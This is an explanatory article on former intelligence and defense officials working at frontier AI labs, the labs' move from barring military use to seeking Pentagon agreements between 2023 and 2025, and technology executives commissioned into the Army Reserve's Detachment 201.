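# National security officials at AI companies and technology executives in the military reserve

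## The people, the companies and the turn to defense work

The few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models are usually called frontier AI labs, or labs for short. In the United States they include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; and Meta, which publishes the Llama models. Since 2024 several labs have put former intelligence and defense officials on their boards, policy teams and advisory councils. In June 2025 the US Army also started commissioning technology executives as part-time reserve officers who keep their civilian jobs.

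During the same period, the labs went from barring or avoiding military work to permitting and seeking it. This defense turn took place mainly between 2023 and 2025. At the end of 2023, OpenAI's published rules still banned military use, and Google still stood by a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons. By mid-July 2025, four labs had agreements with the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. The former officials' role in this change is disputed.

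In Washington, the movement of people between government posts and the companies that government regulates or buys from has long been called the revolving door. The worry is that an official may go easy on a future employer, or that a company may gain access and inside knowledge that its rivals lack by hiring a former official. One common safeguard is recusal, which means staying out of an official matter because of a personal or financial interest in it. Recusal restrains people while they hold public office. It does little about former officials who have already joined a company that sells to the government, and other rules cover them.

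### Five kinds of tie

"Former general joins AI company" can describe very different amounts of power, depending on the job.

A company's board appoints the chief executive and can approve or block a change of strategy, so a former official with a seat has a say in whether the company pursues defense work at all. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once directed the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in June 2024. But he has one of several votes, and boards seldom negotiate individual contracts.

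Staff draft the rules for customers, prepare bids, and know which Pentagon office handles what. In November 2026, OpenAI filled a post of this kind with Dan Driscoll, who had stepped down as secretary of the Army two months earlier. *OpenAI's hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation* (Rogelberg, 2026) described Driscoll's task as advising OpenAI's public and private partners on how to modernize national security policy and strategy with AI. An employee in such a post has no vote on the company's direction but may still do more than any director to bring in a particular agreement.

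An advisory council has neither the vote nor the workload of a board of directors. Executives are free to ignore its advice, and outsiders can't easily judge how often they listen. The members' names can still give a company credibility, even if nobody asks for their expertise. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University London, observed in Computer Weekly's *Silicon Valley execs sworn in to US Army reserves specialist unit* that venture-backed defense firms recruit former military people for credibility as well as expertise.

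Former intelligence officers who run corporate security should probably be considered separately from the rest. Their job is to protect the company's staff, its buildings and above all its model weights, the files that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. When Google revised its safety framework in February 2025, for example, it added recommendations on where to concentrate defenses against such theft, according to its *Responsible AI*. Even a lab that had never sold anything to an army would need people who know how foreign spies operate, so hiring them is weak evidence of an interest in defense contracts.

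Executives who take reserve commissions instead advise the military while staying on their company's payroll, as the members of the Army Reserve's Detachment 201 have done since June 2025. Schwarz called the arrangement "the other end of the revolving door." The Army has said that these officers have no say in which contracts it signs. It also told reporters that they must recuse themselves from any matter affecting their financial interests, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. They can still influence what the Army wants to buy, which matters a good deal to anyone who sells to it.

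### The defense turn, date by date

Much of the turn to defense work took place in usage policies, the rules a lab publishes on what customers may do with its models. The rest consisted of partnerships and Pentagon awards.

- 10 January 2024: OpenAI rewrote its usage policy. The old text had banned "military and warfare" and "weapons development" as activities with a high risk of physical harm. In the new text the ban on developing or using weapons survived and the words "military and warfare" were gone, as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported. A spokesman told the outlet that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and he named cybersecurity tools planned with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) confirms the date.

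- Mid-2024: Anthropic wrote exceptions to its usage policy into contracts with selected government agencies. In Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* the company gave legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis as the permitted use, with examples such as exposing covert influence campaigns and warning of possible military activity early enough for diplomacy. Its limits on weapons, disinformation, censorship and malicious cyber operations stayed in force for these customers too. The exceptions covered only models below a certain level on Anthropic's own scale of risk.

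- November 2024: Meta opened Llama to US defense and national security agencies and to the contractors that serve them. Clegg (2024), in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*, listed Lockheed Martin, Palantir, Anduril and Booz Allen among the partners. The uses he described ran from sorting aircraft maintenance documents to planning operations and finding adversaries' vulnerabilities. Anyone can download Llama, so the change lay in permission more than in access; Gizmodo noted that it departed from Meta's own acceptable use policy.

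- 7 November 2024: Anthropic and Palantir, a data-analysis company with large military contracts, announced that US intelligence and defense agencies could use Claude inside Palantir's software on Amazon's cloud. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) fixes the day. In their release Anthropic and Palantir specified an environment with the Pentagon accreditation known as Impact Level 6, which allows classified work. The Palantir executive quoted there, chief technology officer Shyam Sankar, became one of the first officers of Detachment 201 seven months later.

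- 4 December 2024: OpenAI and Anduril, a maker of military hardware and software, announced a partnership on defense against drones, which Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024) reported the same day. In the joint release, which Soldier Systems Daily reprinted as *Anduril Partners with OpenAI to Advance U.S. Artificial Intelligence Leadership*, the companies planned to train models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations. The aim was to help forces detect, assess and respond to attacks in real time.

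- 4 February 2025: Google replaced its AI principles. In 2018 Google had listed applications it would not pursue, among them weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. The new version has three broad tenets and no such list. Google promised to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and to weigh benefits against risks case by case.

- 16 June and 14 July 2025: the Pentagon made awards of up to $200 million each to four labs. OpenAI's came first. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2025), named Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, apparently counting OpenAI's June award among the four.

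OpenAI and Google both described their rewrites without mentioning what they had removed. In its January 2024 changelog entry, OpenAI said the purpose was clarity and more specific guidance, and did not use the word "military". In its February 2025 post, Google wrote about global competition and democracies working together on national security, and readers had to compare the old principles with the new ones to see that the weapons pledge was gone. The dates in the list are firm, but the companies' stated reasons should be treated with more caution.

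The turn was also less abrupt than the list makes it look. Google's 2018 pledge followed an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon program to analyze drone footage with AI, and Google let that contract lapse, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). But in the post containing the pledge, Google also promised to keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. OpenAI's models reached secret government systems well before OpenAI had an award of its own. Microsoft, which resells them, put GPT-4 into its top-secret government cloud in May 2024 and in August agreed to bundle OpenAI's models with Palantir's tools for military and intelligence customers, according to Fortune (2024).

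Some labs kept limits on weapons. Under the usage policy that took effect on 20 November 2026, OpenAI still forbids customers to use its services to develop, buy or use weapons, and it requires its own approval for any national security use. It also reserves the right to grant exceptions to particular partners. Anthropic has a similar clause, which allows it to tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authority if it judges the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* points out that no mechanism exists for telling the public which exceptions the company has granted. Published usage policies are therefore a poor guide to what the Pentagon may do, though a fair one for ordinary customers.

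What counted as a weapon was in question from the start. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, told The Intercept in January 2024 that the new wording seemed to let OpenAI support military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the narrow sense. She thought such a distinction would be disingenuous, because a weapon is one part of a larger system that also includes command and control. Within the year, OpenAI's partnership with Anduril came close to weapons development. The companies presented it as protection for soldiers under drone attack, which it is, but a system that helps troops respond to a lethal threat in real time is closer to the use of force than the cybersecurity tools OpenAI first gave as an example.

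### What an award of $200 million means

The $200 million that press reports often give as the value of each contract awarded in summer 2025 is a ceiling, the most the Pentagon may spend under the agreement. The amount it obligated, or committed to spend, was far smaller. The US Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025) lists OpenAI's award at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or 1 percent, obligated at signing. Anthropic's award began with the same obligation, according to the federal record reproduced by the contract-data service HigherGov, and so did Google's, according to EnvZone's *Google Public Sector Lands $200M DOD Contract to Develop Frontier AI* (2025).

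The sum did not grow quickly, at least for OpenAI. HigherGov's record, last updated on 31 March 2026, still showed about $2.0 million obligated. The end date had moved a year later, to June 2027, and the potential value had risen by one dollar.

These amounts are tiny for a lab. Anthropic lost its agreement in February 2026 in a quarrel with the Pentagon that ended with OpenAI announcing its own new deal. Fortune (2026) reported at the time that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion in revenue that year. The agreement's entire ceiling, paid out in a single year, would have been roughly 1 percent of that. If the labs turned to defense for the money, they must have expected most of it to come from something other than these four awards.

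Each record covers one agreement and leaves out what agencies pay for the same models through Palantir, Amazon or Microsoft. The models were used more widely than one would expect from the $2 million. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) that the department and other security agencies used Claude extensively, for purposes including intelligence analysis and modeling and simulation. All four labs were to build prototypes. The awards to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were "other transaction agreements," which Calibre Defence's *Defence AI* describes as a binding but flexible way to fund research and prototypes outside many of the regulations on ordinary contracts. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition. On the day of OpenAI's award, the Navy section of the same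 bulletin listed one such follow-on contract, worth up to $96 million, for the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, with no other bidder. A lab might reasonably accept a small prototype award for the chance of a production contract later.

The Pentagon and OpenAI also described the work somewhat differently. The Pentagon wanted prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains." In its announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote about health care for service members, program and acquisition data, and cyber defense, but did not mention warfighting. It added that every use had to comply with its policies.

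An appointment close in time to a defense contract does not show which led to the other. Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in June 2024 and the Anduril partnership followed in December, so he may have helped bring it about. But OpenAI had dropped its ban on military use in January, five months before he joined, and already had a DARPA project in view, so it may have wanted a general because it had decided to seek defense customers. Outside pressure may also have led to both, since Meta, Google, and OpenAI with Anduril all justified their moves by citing an international race for AI. Deciding between these explanations requires evidence about who proposed a deal, when the talks began, and whether labs without such people on their boards also turned to defense work.

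## Former officials at the labs, 2021 to mid-2025

People with intelligence backgrounds held posts at OpenAI and Anthropic while both companies still avoided military work. Will Hurd, a former CIA officer who had served three terms in Congress as a Republican from Texas, joined OpenAI's board on 3 May 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out. In its announcement, OpenAI (2021) gave half a sentence to his two decades in government and national security. It said it needed expertise in public policy and pointed to bipartisan legislation Hurd had co-written on a national AI strategy.

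Hurd gave up his OpenAI board seat in June 2023 to run for president, according to The Hill's *Hurd says he was ‘freaked out’ by briefing while on OpenAI board*. He was the third director to leave that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (July 2023). OpenAI's ban on military use was still in force when he left, and he has no documented role in its removal. He later argued publicly for tighter control of AI. In an op-ed, he recalled that only one other briefing in his security career had frightened him as much as the one on the system that became GPT-4. He wanted developers to obtain a federal permit before releasing a powerful model, much as a company needs one to build a nuclear plant.

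Anthropic's early tie to the national security world was through its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five outsiders with no financial stake in the company. The Trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors, and it was to elect a majority of the board within four years. One of the first trustees was Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, who had earlier directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The seat gave him little influence over customers. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company did not expect the trustees to intervene in everyday decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It expected them to act in extreme cases, for instance to make sure that managers tested future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to market.

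Matheny resigned in December 2023, about half a year before Anthropic wrote its first exceptions for government agencies, and he has no documented role in them. *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* reproduces Anthropic's explanation that he wanted to preempt conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and fellow trustee, left in April 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. OpenAI put him on its board in September 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026). So people moved in both directions between labs and government, and some worked on the safety of models rather than on defense.

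By the end of 2023 Anthropic also employed a former White House official, Michael Sellitto, as its head of geopolitics and security. He had worked on cybersecurity policy from 2015 to 2018 at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. According to SCAI's *Michael SELLITTO* (2023), he came to Anthropic by way of a Stanford AI institute, and his job was to study how AI affects international relations and security.

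Anthropic may have been dealing with intelligence agencies by then. Poulson reported in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* that the company had collaborated with the CIA and Australia's Office of National Intelligence since at least late 2023, and that it had hired Steve Sloss, formerly of Palantir, to pitch its models to US intelligence agencies. The report appeared in Poulson's own newsletter and deserves some caution. A former employee of a contractor such as Palantir may know as much about selling to these agencies as a retired official does, but would not appear in a list of former officials.

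### Katrina Mulligan and OpenAI's first national security staff

When OpenAI dropped its ban on military use in January 2024, hardly anyone on its staff had worked in national security. Katrina Mulligan, who came to lead its national security work, recalled at a conference on 17 July 2025 that she had joined about a year and a half earlier. Nobody else at the company had such a background then, she said, except perhaps the policy executive Anna Makanju (transcript in Aspen Security Forum, *Cracking the Code*, 2025). *How OpenAI Hacked The Military-Industrial Complex* (Burke, 2026), a critical article in the investigative outlet The Lever, dates her hiring to February 2024. The article misdates OpenAI's partnership with Anduril by half a year, so its other dates need some care, but this one fits Mulligan's recollection.

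In her last government post, Mulligan was chief of staff to Christine Wormuth, who was then secretary of the Army. Before that, according to Aspen Security Forum's *Katrina Mulligan*, she was the second-ranking official in the Pentagon office for special operations and low-intensity conflict, which oversees the military's special forces. Burke quotes Seth Harp, a journalist who covers those forces, as saying that her connections there could help OpenAI if it sought classified funding. Burke's article does not identify any classified contract with OpenAI.

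In UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), Mulligan said her work on a given day might include designing guardrails for how customers use the technology, structuring an agreement with the Pentagon, or negotiating terms. She said she left government because she had become convinced that AI companies would make the decade's most important national security decisions.

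The evidence that she worked on OpenAI's first direct Pentagon award is limited and circumstantial. On 2 June 2025 she told a conference in Washington that she was working on four projects, including one with the Department of Defense and another with the intelligence agencies, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. She gave few details. The Pentagon announced the award two weeks later. She probably played some part in it, but that is an inference from her job description and the timing.

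At Aspen she said more about how she and her colleagues win officials over. They built demonstrations of how the models could help develop drones, analyze satellite images and maps, and take tedious work off cybersecurity staff. She recalled that early conversations with the government were almost entirely about risk, but that by mid-2025 they were as much about what the country stood to lose by adopting AI too slowly.

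She also described informing the government about new models, a job that has little to do with sales. The government has no routine way to examine the most advanced models before their release, and she thought it needed one. In the meantime, it learned about them because people like her and Tarun Chhabra, her counterpart at Anthropic, told their employers that they had to talk to the national security community. This may be the best argument for having former officials at a lab, since they know whom to call. But it also relies heavily on the judgment of a few employees whose companies hope to sell to the people they are calling.

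### Paul Nakasone on OpenAI's board

Paul Nakasone's appointment drew the most attention of any in this period. A career Army officer, he served with cyber units in the United States, South Korea, Iraq and Afghanistan and helped create US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks. He was leading the command's Army branch in 2018 when President Trump picked him to head both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government networks. President Biden kept him in both jobs. He retired in February 2024, according to *OpenAI just beefed up its security credibility* (2024), an Associated Press story in Fortune.

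Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board on 13 June 2024, four months after he retired from the Army. Vanderbilt University's *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) lists three of his other commitments, all at the university: founding director of its national defense institute, research professor of engineering, and special adviser to the chancellor.

OpenAI (2024) gave cybersecurity as its reason. The company wanted his help protecting its training supercomputers, model weights and customer data against increasingly sophisticated attackers. It also hoped to learn how AI could detect attacks on hospitals, schools and banks. The announcement does not mention military customers, although OpenAI had already dropped its ban on them.

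Nakasone's first assignment was the board's Safety and Security Committee, then two weeks old. OpenAI (2024) formed the committee on 28 May to advise the full board on critical safety and security decisions for all the company's projects. The committee could only make recommendations. It had 90 days to review OpenAI's safeguards, after which the board would choose what to adopt and publish an update. The chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on the committee along with five of the company's technical and policy experts, so the people who ran the safeguards also helped to review them.

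By September 2026, according to Axios, the committee had become part of the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, which has authority over safety practices at the for-profit company, and Zico Kolter chaired it. OpenAI's 2024 description of the committee's work did not mention customers or contracts. Nakasone's formal say over defense business came from his vote on the full board.

Edward Snowden, who leaked NSA documents in 2013 and has lived in Russia since, condemned the appointment within a day. *Edward Snowden eviscerates OpenAI's decision* (Roytburg, 2024) quotes his post, which told people never to trust OpenAI or its products and called the appointment "a willful, calculated betrayal of the rights of every person on earth." Snowden wrote that there was only one reason to put an NSA director on a board, but did not say what it was. He presumably meant surveillance, since people tell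 ChatGPT things they tell few others, and the NSA, which Nakasone ran, collects communications on a vast scale.

Snowden offered no evidence that OpenAI planned to pass users' conversations to the NSA. The government would hardly need a friendly board member for that, because it can compel American companies to hand over data. His charge is stronger as a point about voluntary cooperation. When a company can legally refuse an NSA request, a board member who ran the agency for six years may be more willing than others to agree, and users would never find out.

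Others objected to the way OpenAI had presented the appointment. Responsible Statecraft's *Former NSA chief revolves through OpenAI's door* granted that AI safety was very important but argued that OpenAI should not use it to push the appointment through. The timing gives this objection some weight. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Appoints Former Head Of US Cyber Command To Its Board* recounts that in May OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for the long-term safety of its models, after the team's leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, left the company. Leike accused OpenAI of putting speed ahead of safety. Nakasone knew how to keep intruders out of computer systems, but his career had not obviously prepared him for the different problem of ensuring that a model does what its makers intend.

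Mark Warner, the Democrat who headed the Senate Intelligence Committee, also defended the appointment. In Axios' *OpenAI adds former NSA chief to its board*, he called Nakasone a "huge get" and said that nobody in the security community was more respected. He mentioned the general's knowledge of cybersecurity and election security, and his realism about China.

OpenAI's stated reason is fairly plausible, since few people know more than Nakasone about the foreign hackers who might try to steal a lab's model weights. Rob Joyce, the NSA's former cybersecurity director, was also already advising OpenAI on security when it set up the committee. But the company could also have wanted an introduction to the Pentagon for commercial reasons.

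Nakasone's role in OpenAI's defense business is much harder to establish. In June 2025 The Washington Times described him as a facilitator between spies and AI makers but named no deal he had facilitated. He interviewed Altman on stage at Vanderbilt, where Altman said OpenAI was proud to work in national security, according to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*. The interview made the connection public but is little evidence of who negotiated what.

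The closest link is a contract that Poulson found in federal procurement records. Cyber Command, which Nakasone led until he retired, agreed to pay OpenAI $3.5 million for training on AI platforms. The sum is small, but it is about 75 percent more than the Pentagon had committed under the better-known $200 million award. Poulson asked OpenAI whether it had done anything to address a real or apparent conflict of interest, but the company did not respond. No document shows that Nakasone took part in the deal, and Cyber Command may have bought the training for the same reasons as any other large organization. But if OpenAI had kept him out of the matter, it could easily have said so.

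### Sasha Baker and the review of military uses

OpenAI hired Sasha Baker as head of national security policy. Burke dates the hire to August 2024. She had been acting under secretary of defense for policy, the Pentagon's senior official for strategy and plans. Perry World House's *Sasha Baker* also lists a year as senior director for strategic planning at the National Security Council and earlier jobs with Senator Elizabeth Warren and Defense Secretary Ashton Carter.

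On 24 October, two months after Baker arrived, OpenAI (2024) described how it decided which government work to accept. The Product Policy and National Security teams jointly led a formal review of each proposed national security use, checking it against the company's usage policy and a set of values such as democracy and safety. OpenAI had developed this framework over "the past several months," so the work may have begun before Baker came. The company did not name the people who wrote the framework.

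In that post, OpenAI said it was helping DARPA with cyber defense and the US Agency for International Development with paperwork, and that it could imagine future work on logistics, translation and the study of civilian harm. Six weeks later it announced its partnership with Anduril. Under OpenAI's rules, the National Security team should have helped to review that partnership before it went ahead. This is the strongest connection between the former officials at OpenAI and a defense agreement before 2025, but it rests only on a published procedure. OpenAI has not said publicly what the reviewers concluded or whether they asked for changes.

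The procedure's weakness is that people whose job is to bring in national security customers also help judge whether those customers' plans are acceptable. By her own account, Mulligan does both. OpenAI could fairly answer that somebody who has never worked in the Pentagon would struggle to tell a harmless use from a dangerous one, and joint leadership with the Product Policy team offers some protection. But a reviewer from outside the sales effort would be better placed to reject a customer's plans.

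Baker has no documented part in the June 2025 award. Her public role becomes clearer in 2026, when she and Mulligan spoke at a staff meeting about OpenAI's new Pentagon deal, according to Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026). Mulligan also defended the deal's limits on social media, according to The Intercept (2026). That April, Baker told a conference that the government would have to train a generation of analysts, service members and diplomats to keep applying human judgment when working with AI. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) notes that she took the phrase "appropriate human judgment" from the Pentagon.

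Several of OpenAI's other hires had security backgrounds but did different work. Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, who also arrived in August 2024, had both held defense posts but came most recently from the Commerce Department's chip factory subsidy program. OpenAI hired them to work on data centers and infrastructure. Matt Rimkunas and Meghan Dorn, former aides to the Republican senator Lindsey Graham, joined that year and registered as lobbyists. In October Dane Stuckey came from Palantir to run information security. Lazzaro (2024), in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military*, conceded that Stuckey's hiring might mean nothing by itself, but saw it as part of a drift toward defense because he had worked at Palantir. It seems to be weak evidence of such a drift, since he was hired to run information security.

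Of the former officials who joined OpenAI by mid-2025, Joseph Larson has the most specific documented role in a contract. He had been deputy chief digital and artificial intelligence officer at the Pentagon and then an executive at Anduril before becoming OpenAI's head of government in July 2025. His old Pentagon office had given OpenAI its award a month earlier, so he could not have helped win it as an OpenAI employee. But according to Burke, the Pentagon contacted him in early 2026 when its talks with Anthropic were failing, and he reportedly directed OpenAI's work on the replacement deal.

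### Tarun Chhabra, Richard Fontaine and Anthropic

Much of Anthropic's hiring from the National Security Council came after the Biden administration ended in January 2025. Tarun Chhabra had been the Council's coordinator for technology and national security since 2021, with the rank of deputy assistant to the president. According to Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, he led US policy on export controls and on technology competition with China. He became Anthropic's head of national security policy. His exact start date is unclear, but he was there by 30 May 2025, when Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* mentioned his hiring.

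*What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that opposes such hiring, names two other Council staff who went to Anthropic, Benjamin Della Rocca and Kristine Lee. It doesn't give their start dates or connect either of them to a particular contract. Ben Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, advised the company from outside. Elizabeth Kelly, another former White House official, joined in March 2025 as head of "beneficial deployments," according to The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*.

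Anthropic's hiring of former officials created some ill will in the Trump administration, though such hires are supposed to win goodwill in government. Semafor reported that administration officials, already angry that Anthropic was lobbying against a bill they wanted, had complained about Chhabra and Kelly by name at a White House meeting. David Sacks, the administration's AI czar, later publicly criticized Anthropic for the same hires. A former official's contacts are most useful while the people he knows are in power. Mulligan of OpenAI made a similar point at Aspen, saying that the labs had spent a long time educating senior officials about AI and had to start again after the 2024 election with "a whole new cast of characters."

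Despite the resentment, the Pentagon gave Anthropic its award on 14 July 2025, six weeks after Semafor's report. Chhabra has no documented role in the award. Three days later he sat beside Mulligan at Aspen and praised the administration's pursuit of "AI dominance." He wanted the labs and the Pentagon to work out together how forces might use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) in war. In his experience, AI spread fastest through the military when a senior commander started using it and then ordered everyone else to do the same.

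His post could have more to do with policy than with sales. He specialized in export controls in government, and at Aspen he called for them again as part of the competition with China. The evidence that he dealt with contracts is indirect and comes from 2026. The Daily Wire's *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown in Trump’s War Department* states that his team took part in that year's negotiations with the Pentagon. The outlet is partisan and was looking for Democratic influence, but the claim is plausible because a company's national security staff would normally handle such talks.

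In early June 2025 Richard Fontaine, who runs the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He had worked at the National Security Council, at the State Department and in Congress, and had spent four years on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders. Wiggers (2025), in *Anthropic appoints a national security expert to its governing trust*, noted that the news came a day after Anthropic announced models designed for national security customers.

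The structure of the Trust makes Fontaine an unlikely dealmaker, although the timing of his appointment looks bad. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, and the company has stated that trustees hold no financial stake in it. Trustees elect directors and give advice. Anthropic had also written exceptions for intelligence agencies a year before he joined, and by then had been working with Palantir on defense for seven months. He has no documented part in any contract. Intelligence Community News' *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors* shows that he later also joined the company's national security advisory council, which brought him closer to its government business.

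Anthropic was also much more open about its reasons than OpenAI had been a year earlier. OpenAI had presented a general as an expert on protecting computers. When Anthropic announced Fontaine's appointment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke of keeping democratic nations in the lead and of the global balance of power. By mid-2025, labs evidently felt less need to give a reason other than national security for hiring experts in it.

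### Google, Meta and xAI

Most of the reporting on former officials concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, but this does not mean the other labs had none. The Revolving Door Project's account covers only people who served under Biden and does not profile Google or xAI.

It does cover Meta, where all the former Biden staff it counts came from the State Department or the White House. Molly Montgomery, a former deputy assistant secretary of state for Europe, became a director of public policy. Alicia Romano, who had advised the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology, also went into public policy. Steven Schram, another former State Department official, manages a child safety project. The account gives no start dates for the three and does not link any of them to Meta's November 2024 decision to open Llama to defense agencies.

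At least one former official, Connie LaRossa, worked on Google's national security team. She had been legislative director at the Department of Defense and a deputy assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Burke mentions her time at Google only in passing, because she had moved to OpenAI by then.

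## Technology executives commissioned into the Army Reserve

On 13 June 2025, the day before the US Army's 250th birthday, four men from the technology industry were sworn in at a base in Virginia as lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve. Unlike Mulligan, Chhabra and their colleagues, who had left government to work for labs, these four moved from industry into government service, though only part-time. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) described them as senior advisers who would help the Army find "rapid and scalable tech solutions to complex problems." Their unit, Detachment 201, is named after the code a web server sends when it has created something new.

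### Where the idea came from

The plan took shape in a Pentagon personnel office. Brynt Parmeter, a former Army officer, came to the department from a personnel job at Walmart, according to DefenseScoop's *Brynt Parmeter, former Walmart exec, tapped to be DOD's first-ever Chief Talent Management Officer*. He took up the new post of chief talent management officer in April 2023 (Shinego, *DOD talent chief aims to reform hiring to attract Gen Z*).

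In October 2024 Parmeter told The Wall Street Journal that he wanted technology executives to join the reserves. They would enter at middle to high ranks and help strengthen the Pentagon's cyber capabilities, according to a summary of the interview in Daily Caller News Foundation's *'Help Us Solve Our National Security Problems'*. TechRadar's *US government wants to recruit tech leaders to help boost security* (2024) reported that his superiors had approved the project but nobody had decided which ranks the executives would hold. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, had already said that he "would be first in line to join."

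Army officials have given two different dates for the start of the talks. According to Defense One's *The Army's not sure what its new 'Executive Innovation Corps' will actually do* (2025), Major Matt Visser, a spokesman, told reporters in June 2025 that the defense secretary's office had suggested the idea to the armed services about 18 months earlier, around the end of 2023, and that the Army had volunteered to run a pilot. But Task & Purpose's *The Army launched a website so tech bros can sign up* (2025) reports that officials said the idea dated from fall 2024 and that the Army learned of it in late February 2025. Both accounts could be partly right if the Pentagon sounded out the services early and the Army only began looking at executives a year later. In either case, the plan is older than the second Trump administration, so the administration's friendliness to Silicon Valley can't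 fully explain it.

But that friendliness probably helped. Dan Driscoll, then secretary of the Army and now an OpenAI employee, wanted start-ups to take business from the large traditional contractors. He said in May 2025 that he would count it a success if one of those contractors went out of business within two years, according to Breaking Defense's *Palantir, Meta, OpenAI execs to commission into Army reserve, form 'Detachment 201'*. The administration had also nominated an Anduril employee, Michael Obadal, as the Army's second-ranking civilian.

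Besides volunteering himself, Sankar was described by Army officials as the "brainchild" behind the unit. They told Task & Purpose that he had informally recruited the other three, including Bob McGrew, a former engineering director at Palantir. Sankar introduced his recruits in an essay for The Free Press on the morning of the ceremony, writing that none of them needed to pad their résumés.

An executive of a major Army supplier picked three of the first four members of an Army unit. Wired, quoted in Defense One, objected that one might have expected the Army to study which talents it needed and then hold an open call. The Army's Human Resources Command screened the men afterward, and a board of officers decided what rank their skills deserved. But vetting a contractor's friends and colleagues is a much weaker safeguard than choosing among applicants.

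The executives were also commissioned quickly, in less than four months if the Army really first heard of the plan in late February. Before Detachment 201, a direct commission usually took about 18 months, according to Brigadier General Gregory Johnson, who directs the Army's military personnel management, in Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*.

### Earlier civilians in uniform

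Colonel Dave Butler, spokesman for the Army's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that there was "plenty of precedent" for the unit. He said the Army used to commission top civilian talent during wars and was now doing so beforehand, to prepare for war and deter it. He gave no examples, but the best known is William Knudsen, the former head of General Motors, whom President Roosevelt made a lieutenant general in January 1942 to speed up war production. Knudsen started at a far higher rank than anyone in Detachment 201, but the country was at war, and he had resigned from General Motors in 1940 to work for the government full-time.

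The Army has long used direct commissions in peacetime to make civilians officers for their professional skills, without the usual officer training and promotions. Most have gone to doctors, lawyers and chaplains. The Army commissioned only about 50 officers a year this way, according to *Army modernizes Direct Commissioning Program to accelerate access to critical talent* (Lincoln, 2026). TechRadar was therefore wrong to report that Parmeter's plan would give civilian professionals ranks and uniforms for the first time.

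The Army had a direct-commission route for technical specialists before Detachment 201 existed. On 2 June 2025, eleven days before the executives' ceremony, William Fritts joined the Washington Army National Guard through a direct-commission program for cyber warfare officers. He became a captain, two ranks below lieutenant colonel. *Army revamps direct commissioning program to accelerate recruitment* (Lincoln, 2025) includes a photograph of his ceremony.

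The Pentagon could also have sought the same advice without commissioning anyone. Civilian scientists advised it in the Second World War, and today it has the Defense Innovation Board, as Military Times' *Tech execs enlist in Army Reserve for new innovation detachment* (2025) points out. None of the precedents has all the features of Detachment 201, whose members are senior executives holding fairly high rank in peacetime while working for companies that may sell to the Army.

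### Rank, hours, training and pay

Most officers need well over a decade to become lieutenant colonels, who ordinarily command battalions of 300 to 1,000 soldiers. People with direct commissions more often start as captains or majors, according to Task & Purpose's *Army bringing in big tech executives as lieutenant colonels*. All seven members of Detachment 201 started as lieutenant colonels.

The Army made the executives lieutenant colonels, the highest reserve rank the president can give new officers without the Senate's consent, under the statute reproduced in GovInfo's *Commissioned officers*. They would have needed Senate approval to enter the regular Army at the same rank, because the U.S. Code's *Original appointments of commissioned officers* requires it for new appointments from major upward. Because their reserve appointments required no Senate vote, senators had no formal occasion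 to ask Sankar about Palantir's contracts.

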